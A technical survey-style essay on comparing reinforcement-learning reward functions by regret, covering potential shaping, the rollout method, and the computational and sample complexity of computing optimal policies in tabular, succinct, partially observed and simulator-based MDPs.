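# The intractability of computing optimal policies when comparing reward functions

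## Comparing reward functions by the behaviour they produce

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and it alone defines the task. Two reward functions can look alike and lead to opposite behaviour, or look different and lead to the same behaviour. Researchers who write reward functions or learn them from data therefore need a way to tell how much two of them really differ.

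The obvious way to compare reward functions is to find the best behaviour under each and measure how much is lost by optimising the wrong one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a comparison that skips this step, and remarked that finding the best behaviour is often intractable. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "intractable" means.

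### The model and its terms

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has six parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the program can be in, such as a robot's position in a building;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, the rule giving the probability of each next state after an action in a state;
- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state;
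- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to the move from state s by action a to next state s′;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Everything on the list except the reward function makes up the environment. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Running a policy in an environment produces a sequence of moves. The return of that sequence is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Both the environment and the policy may involve chance, so we use the average return, called the expected return. For a reward function R_A and a policy π, it is written J_A(π). An optimal policy for R_A, written π*_A, has the highest expected return that any policy can reach in that environment.

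Regret measures how much expected return is lost by optimising the wrong reward function. If R_A is the intended reward function and an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B, the regret is J_A(π*_A) − J_A(π*_B), where J_A is the expected return under R_A.

### Why anyone compares rewards

In a board game, the reward function is easy to write down because it gives a reward for a win and none for a loss. For most tasks outside games, it is harder to write. Gleave and colleagues point out that even for pushing a peg into a hole using only camera images, people usually have to learn the reward function from data. Tasks that involve people depend on preferences that vary between users. Researchers therefore learn reward functions from demonstrations of the task (inverse reinforcement learning), from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, or from both.

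A learned reward function can be wrong. To check one on a benchmark, experimenters pick a task whose true reward is known, hide that reward from the learning method, and then measure how close the learned reward is to it. Comparing two learned rewards with each other is also useful, because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations and two methods given the same data may return different ones. When the true reward is hard to consult, for instance because each query takes a person's time, experimenters can obtain one good approximation and compare later candidates with that.

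### Why subtraction fails

A reward function on a finite problem is a table of numbers, and the L2 distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their tables. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same problem, gives two reasons why this distance is a poor guide to behaviour. Let R be any reward function that does not treat all behaviour alike. R and 100R rank all policies in the same order, since every return is multiplied by 100, but the L2 distance between them is large. For a tiny positive ε, εR and −εR rank all policies in opposite orders, but the L2 distance between them is close to zero.

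Suppose a program chooses among three options at every step, and R_A gives them rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The L2 distance from R_A to 100R_A is about 127. The distance from 0.01R_A to −0.01R_A is only about 0.026, although the best option under the first is the worst under the second.

Dividing each table by its own length before subtracting removes the effect of scale and fixes both cases, but adding a constant to every entry can still change the distance. If we add 50 to every entry of R_A and −R_A, the tables become 51, 50.8, 50 and 49, 49.2, 50. Neither addition affects which option is best, so the two reward functions still disagree completely. Yet after division by length, the tables are only about 0.017 apart, where the largest possible distance is 2.

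### Potential shaping

Adding a constant is the simplest of many changes to a reward function that leave the best behaviour unchanged. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move left or right gives a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which gives 100. Without discounting, the direct route earns −1 three times and then 100, for a total of 97.

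To make the program learn faster, someone might add 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A move to the right then gives a reward of 2, while a move to the left still gives −1. Moving right and then left returns the bicycle to where it was with a total reward of 1, and it can repeat this forever, which gives more reward than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a target without penalising it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

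The fix is to give each position a potential Φ and add only differences in potential to the reward. Let the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have potential 9. A move right still adds 3 to the reward, but a move left now subtracts 3. Moving right and then left earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as under the original reward. The direct route earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, which is 9 more than under the original reward. Every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9, so a detour that was worse than the direct route by 2 is still worse by 2.

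With discounting, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. When the discounted rewards are summed, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) after T steps. The first term approaches zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected return, stays the same. For example, adding 50 per step with γ = 0.9 is potential shaping with Φ equal to −500 everywhere, and it raises every return by 500.

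Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping and proved that it preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the MDP, the only other change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Course slides from Brown University (2024) help explain why. In the undiscounted case, the added reward must sum to zero around every closed loop of moves, or the program can gain reward by going round the loop, as in the bicycle example.

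The cancelling argument does not use the transition function, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Skalse and colleagues describe another change that preserves optimal policies in a single fixed environment, which is to move reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, every policy has the same expected return whether the action gives a reward of 1 in both cases, or 2 in one and 0 in the other. But if the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, the first version still averages 1, while the second averages 1.8 or 0.2, depending on which state is more likely. Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can therefore have different optimal policies in another.

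### One example in full

Suppose the program with three options now chooses one at every step forever, with γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As before, R_A gives the three options rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 per step. A second reward function, R_B, gives them 0.5, 1 and 0.

| Option repeated for ever | R_A per step | Return under R_A | R_B per step | Return under R_B |
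|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under R_A always takes option 1, and the best under R_B always takes option 2. Someone who cares about R_A but trains on R_B gets 8 instead of the possible 10, a regret of 2.

Whether a regret of 2 is large depends on the scale of the reward function. Under 100R_A, the same mistake would give a regret of 200. Skalse and colleagues therefore divide the regret by the range of returns, which is the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies. Here the range is 10, so the fraction is 0.2. Skalse (2025) notes in *STARC*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that this fraction always lies between 0 and 1.

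Regret also depends on which reward function matters. If R_B matters and the program follows the best policy for R_A, it earns 5 instead of 10, a loss of half the range. Measuring the difference between R_A and R_B with a single number therefore requires choosing which of the two losses to track.

The definition so far assumes that training on R_B finds the best policy, but real training may stop well short of that. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a wider definition, which allows any move from one policy to another that earns at least as much under R_B, and ask how much return under R_A such a move could lose. In the example, a policy that always takes option 1 earns 5 under R_B, and so does a policy that flips a coin at each step between option 2 and option 3. Moving from the first to the second lowers the return under R_A from 10 to 4. This loss of 6 is 0.6 of the range, and much larger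 than the earlier loss of 2. Comparing two optimal policies measures only the loss from fully optimising the wrong reward, and partly optimising it can lose more.

This took a few lines of arithmetic because the problem has one state, three options and no uncertainty. With more states, we have to judge an action by the states it leads to as well as by its immediate reward, so we also need to know or estimate the transition function.

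### The rollout method

When nobody can work out the optimal policies by hand, researchers usually train a policy on the learned reward and look at what it does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of the policy in the environment. They find it in the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. On a benchmark with a known true reward, experimenters commonly report the regret, using a policy trained on the true reward in place of the optimal one.

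The rollout method is appealing because people care about behaviour. Scoring the learned reward on examples held back from its training takes less computation, but it can miss problems that the rollout method catches. Skalse and colleagues observe that such a test covers only the situations in the test data, whereas a policy that optimises the reward will lead to other situations, where the learned reward may no longer agree with the true one. However, the rollout method requires a full run of reinforcement learning for each reward function tested, and its result can be wrong in either direction.

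One error is to reject a learned reward that perfectly matches the user's wishes just because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that does well by it. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. For example, if training on R_A itself gets stuck on option 3, the measured return is 0, the worst possible, and an experimenter who blames the reward would be wrong.

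The opposite error is to accept a bad reward because its fault doesn't show in the test environment. If the test environment offers only options 1 and 3, a policy trained on R_B takes option 1, earns 10 under R_A, and has zero regret. In an environment that also offers option 2, training on the same reward gives a regret of 2. Gleave and colleagues show a similar problem on a three-by-three grid, where two of their hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, have identical optimal policies if every move succeeds but very different ones if moves have random outcomes. They also describe a "memorized" reward that rewards only the states an expert visited. It reproduces the expert's route through a maze, but if the wall is moved, the resulting policy runs into it.

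More computing power may reduce the first error, since longer or better training gets closer to the optimal policy for the reward. It doesn't help with the second, because R_B will still look sound if a perfect optimiser is run in the wrong environment. Gleave and colleagues accept that any method that treats the reward function as a black box, including their own, has predictive power only for the transitions covered in testing.

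### The claim and its context

The remark about intractability comes up in a narrower setting than the rollout method. In the March 2021 text of their paper, Gleave and colleagues make it directly after proving a bound on regret in terms of a reward distance that needs no policy. The bound is tightest when the transitions used to compare the two rewards resemble those that the two optimal policies visit. Choosing such transitions requires knowing where the optimal policies go, and computing those policies is "often intractable". Gleave and colleagues give two reasons. The MDP may be unknown, as when one wants to predict what will happen in the unseen environment where the trained system will be deployed. Even when the MDP is known, reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and may not converge outside trivial environments.

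The intractability is an observation about practice, and the paper contains no theorem on how hard the computation is. The same obstacle applies beyond the paper's setting of picking good comparison data, because computing the regret directly also requires π*_A and π*_B.

The two reasons cover four quite different difficulties, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

- Too many computation steps. The whole MDP is written down and some procedure is sure to find an optimal policy, but the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish. Computer scientists usually mean this by "intractable", and a mathematical proof can settle it for a given class of problems.
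- Too many samples. The transition function is unknown, but the program can act in the environment and record what happens. The question becomes how many trials it needs before a policy computed from the records is close to optimal. Each trial may take a robot's time or put a patient at risk, so the number can be prohibitive even where the computing is cheap.
- An algorithm that does not converge. There is enough data and enough time, and the algorithm in use still diverges, cycles, or settles on a poor policy. That is a failing of the algorithm, and another one might succeed on the same problem.
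- An environment that is not available to compute in. The deployment environment may not exist yet, or nobody may be allowed to experiment in it. Here a faster computer does not help, because part of the input is missing.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the environment is unknown. Gleave and colleagues assume that one typically knows the states, the actions and the discount factor exactly, but learns about the starting distribution and the transition function only by interacting with the environment, so they designed their distance to need neither of the last two. Skalse and colleagues use distances that do depend on the transition function, and they don't consider this a meaningful limitation. They reply that some of their distances need only samples from the transition function, that sampling is always possible in reinforcement learning, and that one can judge a reward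 in a new environment by using that environment's transition function. This is a good reply when somebody can run the new environment or has a faithful simulator of it, but it doesn't address the case Gleave and colleagues raise, in which nobody has yet seen the deployment environment.

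## Computing an optimal policy when the environment is fully known

Suppose we know every state, every action and the probability of every transition in an environment, and we have two reward functions to compare. We don't need to learn anything by experiment, so the only possible obstacle is the number of computation steps. That number depends mainly on whether the environment is given as a full table or as a short set of rules.

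### Value iteration

Value iteration, which Bellman introduced in the 1950s, is a standard way to compute an optimal policy. It works out the best return available with one step left, uses those numbers to find the best return with two steps left, and carries on backwards. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, give the rule as

v_n(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v_{n−1}(s′) ].

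Here v_n(s) is the highest expected return from state s over n steps, R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. Every starting value v_0(s) is zero. A sweep applies the rule once to every state.

For example, suppose an environment has two states, one poor and one rich. In the poor state, the program can stay, for a reward of 1, or search, which gives no reward but leads to the rich state half the time. Once in the rich state, the program receives a reward of 3 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the sweeps go as follows.

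| Sweep | Stay | Search | Value of poor state | Value of rich state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 8.13 |
| Limit | 23.09 | 24.55 | 24.55 | 30 |

Staying is better with one or two steps left, but searching is better with three or more, because the program then has time to recover the reward it gave up while searching.

For each state and action, a sweep adds up a term for every possible next state. This takes |S|²|A| multiplications, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a sweep takes 10 million multiplications.

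The number of sweeps needed grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. After n sweeps, the rewards still left out are worth at most γⁿR_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) turns this bound into a formula for the number of steps one must look ahead to keep the error below ε, log_γ(ε(1 − γ)/R_max). With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, we need 66 sweeps for γ = 0.9, 917 for γ = 0.99 and 11,508 for γ = 0.999.

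A policy based on values with an error of ε can lose more than ε, because it may repeat a small mistake at every step. The loss can reach 2γε/(1 − γ), so a careful user runs extra sweeps to reduce ε. Even so, the problem with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99 takes around ten billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

### Environments in table form

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Value iteration narrowly fails this test. The discount factor 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 binary digits to write, but value iteration would then need more than 2⁵⁰ sweeps, or over a quadrillion.

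Linear programming avoids this problem. It treats the value of each state as an unknown and requires that value to be at least R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action a. The smallest values that satisfy these conditions are the optimal ones, and general methods can find them in polynomial time.

Computing an optimal policy is therefore tractable when the environment is given as a table. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves more precisely that the problem is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It is thus among the hardest problems in P, and using many processors most likely won't speed it up greatly. The paper does give very fast parallel methods for environments where every action has only one possible outcome.

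Policy iteration, a method that many people use in practice, evaluates a policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given that evaluation, and repeats. In *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, Ye (2011) proved that for a fixed discount factor γ, the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound that depends only on the size of the problem, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Without discounting, policy iteration can take exponentially many steps on problems that use average cost. Ye's earlier *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002) gave a different method whose operation count grows with n⁴(log(1/(1 − γ)) + log n), where n measures the size of the problem. The term log(1/(1 − γ)) grows slowly as γ approaches 1, and in base 2 it is only 50 when γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰.

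To compare two reward functions in a tabular MDP, we solve the MDP once for R_A and once for R_B, then compute the return of π*_B, the optimal policy for R_B, under R_A by solving a set of linear equations. If R_B has several optimal policies, the regret may depend on which one we pick. We can find the worst case by removing every action that is not optimal under R_B and solving for the lowest return under R_A using the remaining actions. All of this takes polynomial time, so the claim of intractability is false for tabular MDPs in the computer science sense of the term.

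*Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (Chen and Wang, 2017) proves that any method, even a randomized one, needs a number of steps at least proportional to |S|²|A| to find a near-optimal policy with probability 9/10. This is the size of the transition table, so no method can do this by reading only a small part of the table.

The proof relies on one good entry hidden in a large transition table. In a third of the states, one action leads to a neutral state with reward 1/2 at every step, and all the others lead to bad states with reward 0. A second version of the problem is identical except that one of the actions that led to a bad state now leads to a good state, with reward 1 at every step. A method that misses this entry loses half the return available from that state, and it can find the entry only by searching the table.

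The bound depends on how the table stores its probabilities. If each row holds running totals or a binary tree of partial sums, Chen and Wang's lower bound falls to roughly |S||A|/ε, where ε is, up to a constant factor, the permitted error as a fraction of the largest possible return. With running totals, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the corresponding next state without reading the whole row. A lower bound doesn't prove that a faster method exists, but Chen and Wang cite one that needs about |S||A|/ε² steps under extra assumptions. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, |S||A| is 10,000, whereas the full table has 10 million entries.

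### Environments described by rules

Few environments outside textbooks are specified as tables. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. That sentence fully describes the environment, but the equivalent table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 10 × 2²⁰ transition probabilities, or about ten million.

Liberatore calls an MDP in this shorter form a succinct MDP. If 100 yes/no variables describe the situation, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ states per second would need about 40,000 years for one sweep of value iteration. The number of steps per sweep is still polynomial in the size of the table, but the table is exponentially larger than the succinct description.

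Sometimes the rules offer a shortcut. If the reward is the number of coins showing heads, each coin is a separate problem with two states, and nobody needs the full table. We would like to know whether a clever enough method could always find such a shortcut. To answer this, complexity theorists sort yes/no questions into classes:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
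- NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- PP contains those that amount to asking whether at least half of all possible assignments make a logical formula true.
- NP^PP works like NP, except that the checking program may get the answer to any PP question in a single step.
- PSPACE contains those that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
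- EXPTIME contains those that a program can answer in exponential time.

Each class includes all the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it. EXPTIME-hard problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time solution.

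For succinct MDPs, the usual question is whether any policy earns at least a given expected return. Liberatore notes that this is PSPACE-hard, although it can be answered in polynomial time when the MDP is written out as a table. If the number of steps to plan for is polynomial, a program can follow the possible futures one at a time and store only the current one. This takes little memory but exponential time, because there are exponentially many futures. If the number of steps can be exponential, this method fails, and the general problem is EXPTIME-complete.

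*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) separates "probably intractable" cases, which are complete for NP, NP^PP or PSPACE, from provably intractable ones. The later journal version, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), states that when the process is described succinctly enough, the optimal policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time. Better algorithms or hardware cannot change this for the worst cases.

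An optimal policy can also be too large to store. A policy for 100 yes/no variables must give an action for each of 10³⁰ states, so we can only write it down if it has a compact form, such as "always toss coin 3". Liberatore proved that some succinct MDPs have no optimal policy with a compact form, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse (a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes). This doesn't follow from the hardness of finding an optimal policy, since a policy can be hard to find but short to write down. Although regret is a single number, the exit-state construction below shows that computing it without writing down the policy isn't a general way around the difficulty.

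### Long horizons

A problem with a short description can also take a great deal of work to solve if it has many steps. Balaji and colleagues studied MDPs in plain table form where the program acts for exactly H steps and the input gives H in binary, so thirty digits are enough to specify a billion sweeps. They proved that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete, settling a question open since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1987 paper.

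Value iteration stores only the latest values, but this doesn't always save memory, because the values themselves can become exponentially long. If a value halves at every step, it gains a binary digit each time, so after a billion steps it has about a billion digits. Balaji and colleagues showed that these long numbers can encode the working memory of any program that runs for exponential time, so the optimal first move can depend on that program's output.

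This intractability is less serious for comparing reward functions than it sounds. *Solving h horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log h* (Tseng, 1990) gives a method for approximately solving discounted problems in time proportional to log H, log(1/ε) and 1/(1 − γ). As long as γ is not too close to 1, even extremely accurate approximations take little computation. The hard cases for such problems must therefore be near-ties, where the two best actions have almost the same value and choosing the wrong one causes almost no regret.

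### Seeing less and seeing further

So far we have assumed that the program can observe its exact state. But a robot with one camera can't see behind a door, and a program for medical treatment receives test results instead of observing the disease directly. In a partially observed MDP, the best action depends on everything the program has observed so far, because each observation changes the probabilities of the states it might be in.

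Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the program observes only part of the environment's state, even if the environment is written out as a table. They also found that there is most likely no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy step by step, even after unlimited preparation. If the program observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete, since it only has to choose a fixed sequence of actions. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists, a result that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits to Madani and colleagues (1999).

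Limiting the size of the policy makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) covers partially observed problems with such a limit, for which finding the best policy is NP^PP-complete. The NP part corresponds to guessing a small policy, and the PP part to adding up its return over all possible futures. The limit is realistic, since a trained neural network is also a policy of limited size, but the problem is still far beyond what anyone can solve in general.

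Extra information can make planning harder. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) study an agent that can observe where its actions will lead before choosing one, like a driver with live traffic reports. One step of look-ahead reveals the next state for each action. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible forecasts at every step, but Pla and colleagues found a linear program that still gives the optimal policy in polynomial time.

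Computing an optimal policy with two or more steps of look-ahead is NP-hard. The environment is an ordinary table in both this problem and the standard one, so a tabular environment guarantees tractability only for the standard problem. One extra step of look-ahead is enough to lose that guarantee, assuming P ≠ NP.

### Sampling a few futures

Another approach is to give up on a complete policy and compute just the next action. Kearns and colleagues assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a reward and a random next state. Their method, called sparse sampling, works as follows:

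1. Start from the current state and try each of the k actions C times in the simulator.
2. Repeat this from every state that came up, down to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up the tree. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled outcomes, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
5. Take the action with the highest value at the top, observe the real next state, and start again.

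The running time is on the order of (kC)^H, where C and H depend on the discount factor, the largest reward and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states, so the method works just as well with infinitely many states. The calculation uses only the average value of the states that may follow an action, which a small sample can estimate well even though it doesn't show accurately which states may follow.

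To estimate regret this way, we would run the planner under R_A from the starting state, which gives an estimate of J_A(π*_A). Then we would simulate a program that plans under R_B at every step and add up its rewards under R_A.

The exponent makes the running time impractical. For k = 2, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, Kearns and colleagues' formulas give a depth of 79 and a C of about 5 × 10¹⁰. Their guarantee then requires more than 10⁸⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 10³⁰ states in the succinct example.

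In practice one would use far smaller trees, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to shrink them. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to its square root. Merging copies of the same state helps if only a few states can be reached. If every action has only one possible outcome, C can be 1.

They also proved that no method can avoid exponential growth altogether if it has only a simulator. In a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and none elsewhere, every simulator call returns zero reward until the method reaches that leaf, so it needs a number of calls proportional to 2^H. With rewards of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, this means about 10¹³ calls for γ = 0.9 and about 10¹³⁸ for γ = 0.99.

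Continuous states bring a similar problem. The position and speed of a robot's joints can take any value in a range, so a table can only approximate them with a grid. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), cited by Chen and Wang, proved that under certain smoothness conditions the number of computation steps must grow at least as fast as 1/ε^(2n+m), where ε is the allowed error, n is the number of state dimensions and m is the number of action dimensions. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state dimensions (six angles and six speeds) and six action dimensions, so the exponent is 30, and halving the error multiplies the lower bound by about a billion.

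### Why comparing rewards is as hard as solving

These results all concern finding an optimal policy for one reward function. Comparing two reward functions can be easier, because it doesn't always require finding their optimal policies. For example, we can tell immediately that R and 100R have zero regret, however complicated the environment is. But a short construction of our own shows that no method can compare every pair quickly unless it can also solve hard MDPs quickly.

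Start with any hard MDP with reward function R, and let V* be the highest expected return from its starting state s₀. The hard question is whether V* is greater than some number θ. Now add a new starting state with two actions:

- "Enter" pays nothing and leads to s₀.
- "Exit" pays γθ and leads to an end state that pays nothing from then on.

The exit gives a reward of γθ instead of θ because entering takes one step, which discounts all later rewards by γ. Entering and then acting optimally is worth γV*, so the two choices are equally good exactly when V* = θ. In an undiscounted problem with a fixed number of steps, the exit gives a reward of θ and we allow one extra step.

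Let R_A be the reward function just described, and let R_B pay 1 for the exit and nothing for anything else. Every optimal policy for R_B exits immediately. Under R_A this earns γθ, while the best possible return is the larger of γV* and γθ. The regret is therefore

J_A(π*_A) − J_A(π*_B) = γ · max(0, V* − θ).

The regret is zero exactly when no policy for the original MDP earns more than θ. In other words, R_A and R_B share an optimal policy exactly when exiting is optimal under R_A. Dividing the regret by the range of returns, as Skalse and colleagues do, doesn't affect whether it is zero.

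In the example with the poor and rich states, V* from the poor state is about 24.55. With θ = 20, exiting is worth 18 and entering is worth 22.09, so the regret from exiting is 4.09. With θ = 25, exiting is worth 22.5, which makes it optimal, so the regret is zero.

Some complexity results are about deciding whether V* is at least θ, rather than greater than θ. We can decide this by checking whether exiting is the only optimal first move under R_A, as it is under R_B. If it is, V* is below θ, and otherwise it is at least θ.

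The construction adds only two states and a few rules, so a succinct MDP stays succinct. A fast method for detecting zero regret would therefore give a fast method for every threshold question above, including those that are provably intractable. The construction also applies to approximation. If θ is lower than any possible return, the regret is γ(V* − θ), so we can compute V* from the regret, and an error of δ in the regret becomes an error of δ/γ in V*.

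The device has precedents. Chen and Wang's neutral state is an exit of known value, and *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* adds an initial state to a partially observed MDP to find its optimal performance by binary search. Neither applies the idea to comparing reward functions.

The argument is about regret and shared optimal policies. Other measures of the difference between reward functions may still be easy to compute, but an easily computed measure cannot always equal the regret.

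### Are the hard cases typical?

Hardness theorems describe the worst problems in a class, which may never arise in practice. *Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) observes that reinforcement learning is hard in general but easy in many specific environments. An algorithm required to do well on every MDP must handle even chaotic environments, where quick success should be impossible anyway. The tree with a single hidden reward is a good example, since most real tasks give some hint of progress before the end.

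Abel and colleagues propose to measure difficulty by the share of bad policies, meaning the fraction of all policies with a fixed action in each state that earn no more than a chosen threshold. If 99 per cent are bad, 459 random picks have a 99 per cent chance of including a good one, however many states the environment has. Computing this fraction exactly is NP-hard. Random sampling can estimate it to within a fixed margin, but that doesn't help much when good policies are extremely rare, because the estimate can't distinguish a share of one in a million or one in 10³⁰ from zero.

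*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) surveys other measures of difficulty and distinguishes the difficulty of reaching all the states from the difficulty of finding a good policy once the data have been collected. The diameter, for example, is the average number of steps the best route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. It does not depend on rewards. The sub-optimality gap is the return lost by taking a particular action instead of the best one. Small gaps make it hard to identify the best action, although choosing the wrong one then loses little return. These measures have some predictive value, since performance in the paper's benchmark of small environments was worse in those the measures rated as harder.

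The objection is valid. A PSPACE-hardness proof for succinct MDPs doesn't show that planning in a particular warehouse or video game is intractable, and Gleave and colleagues' "often" needs evidence about the environments people use. But we can't use the measures of difficulty to assume that a large environment is easy either. Computing one of them, the sub-optimality gap, requires the optimal values, so we would have to solve the MDP to find out whether it was easy to solve. Conserva and Rauber also report that there is no theory of hardness for environments too large to represent in a table, except in a few restricted settings.

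Computing regret also requires more than a policy that succeeds at its task. People can often see that a robot has learned to walk, and for many purposes that is enough. But regret is measured against the best possible return, and the return of a successful policy is only a lower bound on that.

Difficulty also depends on the reward function. Abel and colleagues calculate the share of bad policies for a row of states where the program can move left or right, with a reward of 1 for moving right at the far end. In the first version, the reward is 0.05 for moving left and -0.2 for moving right elsewhere. In the second, it is 0.5 for moving left and 0 for moving right elsewhere. Both versions allow the same moves, but the first has a considerably higher share of bad policies. Knowing that the intended reward is easy to optimise in an environment is therefore not enough to assume that a learned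 reward will be easy to optimise there too.

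## Learning an unknown environment by sampling it

The planning methods in the previous section require the transition probabilities. If these are unknown, a program has to estimate them from trials, and the number of trials required depends heavily on whether the program can start each trial from any state.

### Sampling with a simulator

If we have a generative model, the kind of simulator that sparse sampling relies on, the simplest method is the plug-in approach. It calls the simulator n times for each state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP with value iteration or any other planner.

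Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how many samples this takes when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their result concerns action values, where the action value of a state and action is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. To estimate all of them to within ε, it is enough to draw a total number of samples of the order of

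|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

multiplied by a logarithm. With 1,000 states and 10 actions there are 10,000 state-action pairs. If γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million. An error of ε = 1, or one per cent of the largest return, then takes about 10¹⁰ samples before constants and logarithms. A simulator that returns a million transitions per second would produce them in under three hours. At one transition per second, the pace of a physical robot, they would take more than 300 years.

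As with value iteration, a policy based on these estimates can lose more than ε. Zurek and Chen (2026) prove in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that the plug-in approach finds a policy that itself loses at most ε with the same order of samples, for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). With their explicit constants and a ten per cent chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ samples in the example. Their lower bound, which applies to the hardest environments of that size, is about 1.3 million. The formula describes how the number of samples needed grows, but for any particular problem the proofs leave a gap of about eight orders of magnitude between the upper and lower bounds.

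The environments in the lower-bound proof show where the factor of 1/(1 − γ)³ comes from. Every state gives a reward of 1 per step except one dead state, after which there is no further reward. Each action either keeps the program where it is or sends it to the dead state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, most actions keep it in place with probability 0.99, and one hidden action does so with probability 0.9901. Repeating an ordinary action is worth about 50.25, and repeating the hidden one about 50.50. Telling them apart requires distinguishing a 1 per cent chance of leaving from a 0.99 per cent chance. The number of trials needed for each action is roughly the variance of one trial divided by the square of the difference between these chances, or 0.01/0.0001², which is a million. In general the variance is about 1 − γ and the difference is (1 − γ)²ε, so the ratio is 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Since the hidden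 action could be at any of the 10,000 state-action pairs, every pair needs this many trials.

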